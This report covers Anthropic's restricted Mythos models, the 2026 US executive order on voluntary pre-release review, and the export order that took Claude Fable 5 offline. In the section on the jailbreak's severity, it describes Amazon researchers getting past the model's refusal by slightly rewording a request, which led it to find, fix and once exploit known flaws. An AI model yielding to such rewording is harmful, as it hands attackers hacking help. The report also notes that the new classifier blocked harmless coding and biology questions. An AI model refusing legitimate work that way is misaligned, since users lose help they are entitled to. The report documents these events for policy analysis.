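Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available because it had not yet developed safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had a comparable tool. It named twelve launch partners: Anthropic itself; the large cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; Apple; the network equipment maker Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software; and one bank, JPMorganChase.

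Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Herrera and Nolan describe this group as US software companies, chosen in consultation with US security agencies. Anthropic's announcement does not give the organisations' nationalities and mentions only "ongoing discussions" with officials about the model. The company offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

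By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). By then, checking and fixing flaws was taking longer than finding them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models in Mythos Preview's class within six to twelve months and warned that those companies might release them without adequate safeguards.

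Restricting access protected the public from misuse of the model, but left most organisations unable to use it for defence. Foreign governments and businesses pushed for access, and American companies, which rely on software and equipment made abroad, had reason to support some of them. But every new partner created another place from which someone might misuse the model.

In the spring Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and officials approved it. No federal statute specifically required the company to submit the list, and Trump had issued no order on the subject at that point, but Anthropic's cooperation gave the administration a say in who could use the model.

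### The later additions and the South Korean telecoms company

The *Washington Post* reported on 15 June that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations after the government approved the first 111. The *Post* relied on two anonymous White House officials, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*.

Accounts of the report differ on how far the expansion had gone. Herrera and Nolan write that Anthropic told officials it had expanded the list, while Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* says the extra organisations had already received access. The second would be more serious, because officials could no longer object before those organisations used the model. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미국, 앤트로픽 '미토스' 수출 통제…'중국 연계 의혹' 한국 통신사 때문*, a South Korean newspaper article about the *Post*'s report,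 says that Anthropic also took several days to identify the organisations and that the administration began considering export controls.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries were joining, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. That number is close to the 161 in the *Post*'s account, and Gizmodo treats the two as the same expansion. Anthropic said each new organisation had to meet its security requirements before getting access, but it did not say that the government had approved each one.

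One of the roughly 50 additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The *Post* did not name it. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *미, 앤트로픽 AI 수출 통제 이유로 K통신사 거론 촉각*, SK Telecom was the only one of the country's three large carriers with confirmed access to Mythos, and it called the claim of Chinese links entirely untrue. The other two, KT and LG Uplus, said they had never had access.

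The same newspaper noted that all three carriers reportedly use equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in their fixed-line networks. This may explain the suspicion, but it does not show that anyone in China could reach the model through SK Telecom. SK Telecom had recently invested in Anthropic, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations including Korean firms and government*, so the two companies had a commercial relationship as well as a security one.

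A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked it to. The *Post* reported that the episode still damaged officials' trust in Anthropic's ability to protect sensitive technology, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Gizmodo pointed out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the *Post*. A warning from Amazon's chief executive about Fable 5 helped prompt the export order that followed.

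Semafor had reported two days before the *Post* that officials suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Its report, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), based this claim on one unnamed source. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with the company about the export order.

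The evidence for a Chinese link is therefore weak. If the *Post* was right, the officials' complaint about procedure is stronger, because they reviewed one list and then learned that Anthropic was using a longer one. Anthropic could answer that the review was voluntary and that it removed the company when asked. Neither side has published any terms for the arrangement, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had agreed to seek approval for later additions.

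Project Glasswing continued until October, when Anthropic began moving its members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program. The program has three levels of access for security professionals and also covers newer models.

### The May draft and the cancelled signing

While Anthropic was expanding access, White House officials were negotiating how the government should examine future models. They spent months on this and consulted a range of industry executives. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that some officials publicly compared the planned framework to an "FDA for AI". The comparison with the medicines regulator suggested much stronger powers than the draft contained.

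Under the draft, labs could voluntarily give the government access to covered frontier models up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA would lead classified tests to determine which models were covered. Lawfare noted that the drafters expected critics to call this a disguised licensing scheme and wrote an explicit denial into the text.

Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May and had invited AI executives to the Oval Office, but he called off the signing hours beforehand. According to press accounts summarised in Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, each called Trump to object. Sacks had left his post as Trump's AI and crypto adviser in March to co-chair a White House technology council. According to unnamed sources in Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg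 derail Trump AI order*, opponents also found allies at the National Economic Council and among Vance's staff, while OpenAI supported the order.

SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026) reported that Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it." He also said he did not want a "blocker" on the American lead over China. An unnamed source in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said more simply that Trump "just hates regulation" and that Sacks "hated" the order too. The source dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted"; "doomers" is a mocking term for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe.

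Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, were surprised and unhappy, people familiar with the matter told the *Journal*. Wiles told others that Sacks had changed Trump's mind in a last-minute call. She and Bessent then urged Trump to sign a reduced version. He signed it in private on 2 June, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

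The disagreement continued after the signing. Wiles, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, often pushed for more scrutiny, while Sacks, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged Trump to keep oversight light. Some officials privately looked into whether Sacks could profit from blocking regulation. His venture firm holds stakes in Musk's SpaceX and many AI start-ups, and government ethics rules had required it to sell only some of its AI holdings. Musk and Zuckerberg also run companies whose models the framework could cover. Their interests are a reason to examine their arguments carefully, but so are those of OpenAI, whose rivals would face the same review.

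### What the signed order asks of labs

Despite the fight over the order, the signed version differs little from the draft, and Lennett calls the two nearly identical. The most important change cut the maximum period for government access from 90 days to 30. Both versions were voluntary and disclaimed any mandatory licence.

Under the signed text, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer may ask the government whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model. If it does, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners. The developer may also work with the government to choose those partners. The framework must protect confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and guard against misuse by insiders.

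The 30 days therefore count back from the release to trusted partners rather than to the public. For Mythos Preview, a full 30-day review would probably have had to begin in February, because many partners had already used the model for several weeks by 7 April. If the period were tied to general release, it might never have begun, since Anthropic did not plan to release the model generally. The order does not say when access should start if a lab releases a model to the public without first giving it to trusted partners.

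The order's binding instructions apply to government agencies. The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework and create the classified tests, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. They share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a lab might not learn exactly why its model was covered. The tests cover only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the framework.

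CAISI already had voluntary testing agreements with labs, so the June order's main additions were the NSA's classified threshold and a government role in choosing early users.

The order's omissions are at least as important as its provisions. It does not state what happens if officials conclude that a model is too dangerous to release, or who decides if officials and a lab disagree about a partner. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) had reported the first gap the day before the planned May signing. The second concerns a situation similar to the dispute over the Korean telecoms company. The order also creates no rights that a lab could enforce in court, so a lab worried about leaks would need protection from an agreement or another law.

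Much of the order deals with defence against cyberattacks. It directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, to make security tools easier to obtain for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tools can include covered frontier models where appropriate. Glasswing's launch partners included no small organisations of this kind. The Treasury's new clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them and decide which to fix first. Bessent's concern for banks helps explain why the Treasury got this job. The Attorney General must prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

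### The arguments over review before release

Supporters of review worried that a dangerous model could reach attackers before banks and utilities had repaired their systems. Anthropic had chosen to limit access to Mythos Preview, but another lab might choose differently. Early testing would at least give officials time to prepare. Anthropic wrote in April that governments had an essential role in assessing national security risks from AI models, and suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing.

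Trump and Sacks feared that such a review would slow American labs in their competition with China. If rivals were six to twelve months behind Anthropic, a 90-day delay would use up a quarter to a half of its lead. The delay could also harm defenders, who would have to wait for access before looking for flaws. A 30-day review would reduce both problems, and a lab could avoid much of the delay by letting the government test a model while it was still finishing it. But a short review would do little to get flaws fixed, because flaws were already taking longer to fix than to find.

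The other main objection was that voluntary review might become compulsory in practice. Lennett reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order's voluntarism a "continuing fiction" and warned that officials could eventually use such arrangements to influence models' outputs. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, complained by contrast that the order was "voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans".

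Sanders was right about the text of the order, because a lab could release a model despite officials' concerns, or decline to take part, without violating it. Thierer's warning depended more on how officials might use their other powers, such as the export controls that the Commerce Department soon used against Anthropic.

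## The export order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed his order on voluntary review, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls Lutnick's order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

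### From the launch to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

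On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Herrera and Nolan also cite a source who said there had been no earlier warning, but they report that officials would have accepted a fix for the jailbreak instead of a takedown.

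The difference matters because Sacks, who was still advising Trump, later presented the order as a last resort after Anthropic had refused to act. Ninety minutes is too short to build and test a new safeguard, so if the Anthropic source is right, the company's only real choice was whether to withdraw the models. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, so the company probably knew what worried the officials even if they did not explain it.

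Both models were still online when the deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before providing either model abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Bloomberg's report of the text in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., but Anthropic's other models stayed online.

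### Why Americans lost access too

Because of the deemed export rule, the order covered foreigners living in the United States, such as a French engineer in Chicago on a temporary visa, as well as those abroad. It did not cover American citizens or lawful permanent residents inside the country, because the regulations do not count them as foreign persons. The letter also applied to every foreign destination, so its wording seems to have covered an American who took his laptop to Paris.

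To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know each user's location and citizenship or immigration status, which it did not collect. The R Street Institute pointed out that customers register with details like an email address, and that a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country, easily disguises a user's location. Many people also reach the models through software built by Anthropic's business customers, so Anthropic may not know who is using them. It also could not realistically apply for a separate licence for every foreign user.

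*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company suspended access for everyone because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Any foreign user it failed to block could have exposed it to penalties. With a few months' notice, it could perhaps have built an American service with identity checks like those banks use.

Officials had demanded that afternoon that the company withdraw both models. Lutnick could not directly order a domestic recall under export law, but the shutdown met that demand. It is unclear whether he chose a rule about foreigners because he expected this result or because it was the power he could use most quickly.

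Nationality was also a poor guide to who might misuse the model. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and the order did not stop an American from passing Fable 5's answers to someone abroad. But it did bar Anthropic's own foreign employees from the models. Rozenshtein (2026) observed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that these employees could have included researchers the company needed to fix the problem.

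### The talks and the return of both models

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. Sacks wrote on X over the weekend that the problem "should be easily resolved" and that "The ball is in Anthropic's court." The talks ended on Monday with the controls still in place, according to a Wired report cited in The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*. Press accounts at the time said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts say no lab knows how to build.

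Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials for further talks. Fortune (2026) cited people familiar with the talks as saying that Amodei took a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place" to let some trusted partners use Mythos 5, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to organisations listed in an annex to the letter, to their foreign employees or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed blocked, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return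 of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards, probably because officials could check its few users one by one.

Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on Tuesday 30 June. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) sets out the terms of his letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose any malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

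Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services and later through the cloud companies. The order had lasted 18 days, and the public had had access to the model for only about three days before the order.

Anthropic had also added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks forbidden requests. The company said the classifier stopped the technique Amazon had reported in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer the blocked requests. However, Fable 5 would also turn away harmless coding questions more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users soon complained that coding tasks were restricted and questions about basic biology were blocked.

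Anthropic also made broader commitments. It promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and said it would assign staff to help with the tests. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks, provide computing power for joint research and help draft a voluntary standard for the industry. Anthropic was already doing some of this under its agreement with CAISI.

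The government kept some influence over Mythos 5 after 30 June. The licence requirement had gone, but Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials to extend access to the other Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. It had good reason to, since Lutnick could restore the controls with another letter.

### The dispute over the jailbreak's severity

Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep the public from using the underlying model's hacking abilities. The Amazon researchers gave Fable 5 code with known flaws. It refused a direct request to look for security problems, but when they changed the wording slightly, it found and repaired the flaws. An attacker could use the same information to break into an unrepaired system.

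Sacks said the jailbreak made possible the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Neither identified anything Fable 5 had done that other public models could not do.

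Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the jailbreak narrow. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, already known flaws, which models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find without any jailbreak. No tester had discovered a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

Anthropic's later tests found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company had not mentioned this code in its 12 June statement, which made the finding look milder than it was. Under Anthropic's rules for Fable 5, published after the model's return, the automatic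 generation of exploits is blocked. By that standard the safeguards had failed in this case, even if the code gave attackers nothing new.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and served on the government's Cyber Safety Review Board. She concluded that the researchers had asked for things defenders routinely need: fixes for faulty code, an explanation of why the fixes matter and tests to confirm that they work. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that she thought nobody could meaningfully fix the jailbreak, and that trying to would only make the model worse at defence.

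She was partly right. Anthropic blocked the technique almost completely, but the new classifier also stopped legitimate work, as she had predicted.

The only response to Moussouris in these accounts was personal and did not address her technical argument. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her had worsened tensions. Officials were also annoyed that Chris Krebs, whom Trump had dismissed as head of the federal cybersecurity agency in 2020, vouched for her analysis. Anthropic chose her as its reviewer, which is a better reason for caution, but about 100 security professionals, some from competitors such as Google, signed an open letter that reached similar conclusions.

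The letter's signatories also argued that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. But Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as more effective at this than any other model. The security researcher Peter Girnus blamed the company for the government's reaction. He wrote that a company whose press releases keep comparing its product to a weapon should expect a government to believe them (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

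Anthropic could answer that its warnings were about the model without safeguards, and that Amazon's jailbreak had not unlocked the abilities it warned about. Officials could reasonably worry that the next jailbreak would. A successful jailbreak is a reason to fix the safeguards quickly, even before it leads to harm, but it is a less persuasive reason to take the model offline for 18 days, particularly if other developers' models have the same weakness.

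An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar set by Mythos. But GPT-5.5, which had similar cyber skills by public measures, stayed on sale. The official may have known of classified tests that showed a larger gap, but the public evidence favours Anthropic's view of how severe this particular jailbreak was.

Part of the disagreement was about what to measure. After the dispute, Anthropic proposed a scale from 0 to 4, developed with its Glasswing partners, for rating jailbreaks. The score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero overall, regardless of the other criteria. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell, a severe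 flaw in widely used software, would have scored highly in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

If Anthropic's retests are correct, its scale would probably rate the Amazon jailbreak at or near zero. That rating would not be independent confirmation, because the company designed the scale after the dispute. Judging a jailbreak by what it adds to other available models makes sense when deciding about one model, since withdrawing it does not help if attackers can use another. It works less well for the whole industry. If several labs release equally dangerous models, each can cite the others to argue that its own jailbreak adds nothing.

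### The powers that Lutnick cited

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) analyses the two powers that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

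The bureau gives this notice in an "is-informed" letter, which takes effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but no earlier letter had covered every foreigner.

Legal experts disagreed about the strength of the order's legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, called the legal framework "facially plausible" and thought it stronger than the one behind the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

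### Whether using a model online counts as an export

A deemed export occurs only when a company "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person. A Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer back, but never sees the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to cloud computing, which the bureau has treated as a service outside its rules. The bureau also explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release.

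Three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 support the same conclusion. The bureau said in them that remote use of software was outside export controls as long as the provider did not transfer the technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and they were still on the bureau's website in June. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The House would have had less reason to pass the bill if the bureau clearly had that power already, though the government could say that the bill merely confirms it.

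The government could defend the order by pointing to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese labs such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can transfer much of what makes a model valuable, the government could argue that giving access to the model amounts to releasing it slowly.

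The regulations treat a similar risk in ordinary software differently. Programmers can sometimes work out a program's source code from its object code, the version that a computer runs, but the deemed export rule excludes object code. The distillation argument also has little to do with the jailbreak and would apply to almost every AI model available online.

Rozenshtein suggests a more promising argument based on Fable 5's answers instead of the model itself. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which arguably include tools for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gives a foreigner working instructions for such a tool, the answer could be the export. This theory avoids the question of release, because the user plainly receives the answer.

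However, Lutnick's letter covered the whole model, so a user in London could not ask Fable 5 to translate a recipe. Lutnick could defend this by saying that he could not separate dangerous answers from harmless ones if the safeguards did not work. The legal argument would then depend on the disputed question of how badly the safeguards had failed, on which Anthropic had the better evidence.

The order is easier to defend where it covers Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights. They have access to the technology itself, so the deemed export rule fits them much better than it fits customers.

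### Whether the cited powers cover a public model

Section 744.22(b) concerns military intelligence services in specific countries. Lutnick's order applied worldwide, including to allies such as Britain, and he did not say which military intelligence use worried him. Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries.

The government's best justification for the wider ban is that people can reach an online service from anywhere, so a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade. A Chinese intelligence officer could connect through a server in London or recruit someone with a British account. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the bureau a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the same officer could recruit an American, so the evasion argument would justify restrictions on Americans too, which export law does not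 provide for.

The 2018 act fits better because it requires no link to particular countries, and a model that finds thousands of serious software flaws could well be an emerging technology essential to national security. But it is difficult to show that Fable 5 is "technology" in the legal sense, because the definition covers information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name one. The Biden administration had written a rule that specifically controlled model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025, saying it would stifle innovation.

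Fable 5 was also available to the public, and the regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated. Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The government could reply that Anthropic had published a service and not the model, since no customer could download or copy it. That is probably correct, but it hurts the government's case on the earlier question, because it is hard to argue that Anthropic released the model to customers who never received it.

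Commerce could have avoided some of these problems by publishing a rule. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary control category that would define the technical features of concern and apply to every lab. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", as S&P Global (2026) reported.

### Whether the First Amendment protects access

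Bullock doubted that the order would survive a First Amendment challenge because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The precedent is the government's failed attempt in the 1990s to restrict exports of strong encryption. In 1995 the cryptographer Adam Back printed three lines of encryption code on a T-shirt and encouraged people to wear it across the border, to show how hard it was to separate exporting a weapon from sharing information.

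The precedent does not fit exactly, because Anthropic kept Fable 5's code secret. A challenger would have to focus on the model's answers and users' right to receive them. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, argued in a lawsuit filed on 23 June that the model and its answers were "informational materials". Congress has exempted such materials from a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The exemption does not directly limit the 2018 export statute that Lutnick relied on, but Congress wrote it to protect the same interest in the free movement of information.

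The government could respond that it was regulating what a tool does, because code that breaks into a hospital's computers is more a tool than speech, and that the order did not single out any opinion or subject. This is a good argument for restricting working attack code, but a weak one for cutting off the essays, translations and legal research that Fable 5 also produced. A court would probably ask whether officials could have dealt with the danger while restricting less speech, and the classifier that Anthropic built within 18 days suggests that they could.

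Anthropic's history with the Pentagon raises the separate First Amendment question of whether officials were punishing the company. Hegseth celebrated the export order and wrote of Anthropic's removal from the Pentagon that "every passing day proves why that was the right move." His reaction shows hostility, but it is weaker evidence of retaliation than the Pentagon memo Judge Lin relied on, because Hegseth did not issue this order and outside companies' warnings had prompted it.

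Legion asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's statutory powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick lifted the order seven days after the suit began, which gave the government grounds to argue that there was nothing left to decide. U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023) describes the government making the same argument in a long dispute over online files for 3-D printed guns, when officials asked the court to dismiss the claims because the agency no longer regulated the files under the challenged rules. If the argument succeeds, the government can use a doubtful power for a few weeks and give it up before a judge rules.

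### Whether the same standard would stop all new models

Anthropic said on 12 June that a government recall of every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier labs. Taken literally, this is probably true, because no lab could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic had said at Fable 5's launch that people would find ways around some of its safeguards.

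But the government never said it would apply that standard to everyone. The official who described a "Mythos bar" to Axios wanted models at or above that level to go through the administration first, which would exempt weaker models. That would still be a serious restriction, because competing labs were likely to reach the same level within a year. One person familiar with the matter called it "a de-facto licensing regime".

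Officials allowed Fable 5 to return without requiring perfect safeguards. They accepted a classifier that stopped one known jailbreak technique almost every time, along with promises to report and fix later ones. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Labs could continue releasing models under that standard, but they would not know in advance which jailbreaks might trigger an order.

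### Whether the order was prudent

Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the case for acting first. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber abilities, the cautious response was to stop the exports and settle the technical arguments afterwards. Commerce could restore access to the model in a few weeks, but nobody could undo an attack on a hospital or a bank. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said he shared the administration's worry, according to the law firm Steptoe.

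This argument has some weight, given what officials knew on Friday morning. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with little reason to exaggerate, had given them a written report, and several other companies had called. The NSA had been pushing for emergency controls before the launch. With so little time, officials could not rule out that the same technique would reveal more serious flaws.

Officials could have checked Anthropic's main claim quickly, though. By Friday the company was telling them that other public models could do the same thing, and CAISI had agreements to test models from five labs. Trying the same requests on GPT-5.5 would probably have taken only hours. If the results matched, removing Fable 5 would have done little to stop attackers.

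The jailbreak is also a weak reason for including Mythos 5 in the order. Anthropic had given that model fewer safeguards and restricted it to selected partners, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards revealed nothing new about Mythos 5. The order also took the model away from organisations that were using it defensively, to find flaws in their own software. Officials may have been thinking of the earlier dispute over which foreign organisations had access, but in that case they could have asked Anthropic to suspend those partners, as it had done with the telecommunications company.

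A pause of a day or two would therefore have been defensible given what officials knew, even if it later proved unnecessary. The case for keeping every user offline for 18 days is much weaker, because the government had time to test Anthropic's claims and agree narrower limits. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticised the lack of rules on who could switch off a model and on what evidence. Anthropic made a similar complaint, although it wants Congress to give the government power to block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

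At the July hearing, Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" of letting the model spread. When members of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said such assessments were CAISI's job. He confirmed that Commerce had not sent the letter to other departments, such as State, Defense and Energy, for review, and said the law did not require it to.

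Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next lab come forward if review was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route set out in Trump's June order.

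## Amazon and other cloud companies as investors in AI labs

Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest shareholders when it warned officials about Fable 5 in June 2026. It also rented computing power to Anthropic, resold its models and developed competing ones. Amazon profited from Fable 5, but its warning helped get the product taken off the market.

### Andy Jassy's calls on 11 June

The fullest account comes from Herrera and Nolan, who cite two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon for the calls. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak while testing the newly released Fable 5, and the company promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak on a call with White House officials that had been scheduled on another subject. The officials encouraged him to raise it directly with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Jassy spoke to Bessent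 the same day. He described the jailbreak but also stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of frontier models from all labs.

Axios, also relying on unnamed sources, described a more deliberate approach, in which Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night to share a report on how its researchers had reached dangerous parts of the underlying model. Both accounts could be true if Jassy's conversations came first and Amazon sent the written report that evening. But they give different impressions of who took the initiative, and people close to Amazon may have preferred the version in which the subject came up by chance.

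Amazon has confirmed very little. A spokesperson said that for a leading cloud provider "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks", and that it does not share details of such discussions. This suggests that officials asked Amazon for advice, but in both press accounts Amazon raised the subject. The research report is better documented than the calls, because Katie Moussouris, who reviewed it for Anthropic, discussed it under her own name.

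Even less is known about the five or more other companies. Axios did not name them or describe what they told officials. They may have tested Fable 5 themselves, in which case the government had several independent warnings, or they may only have passed on what they had heard about Amazon's finding. Some could have been Anthropic's competitors. The National Security Agency had reportedly been pushing for export controls before the launch, so Amazon's warning may have determined the timing of the order more than the decision to restrict Anthropic.

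Amazon then stayed out of the talks between Anthropic and the government. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked the company had "snitched".

### Amazon's roles and its stake in Anthropic

Amazon first invested in Anthropic in 2023. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) lists investments of $4 billion that year, $4 billion in 2024 and $5 billion in 2026, with a commitment of up to $20 billion more. Amazon made these investments through convertible notes, loans it could exchange for Anthropic shares at an agreed price of about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year. Anthropic sold shares to the public for $83 each in November 2026.

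The table gives the position of Anthropic's two largest outside shareholders when trading began on 19 November. The figures are from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which is based mainly on Anthropic's final prospectus, the document describing the company to buyers of its shares.

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic | 14.6% | 13.4% |
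| Value at $83 a share | About $161 billion | About $147 billion |
| Money invested | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum spending with the company | $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Competing models | Nova | Gemini |

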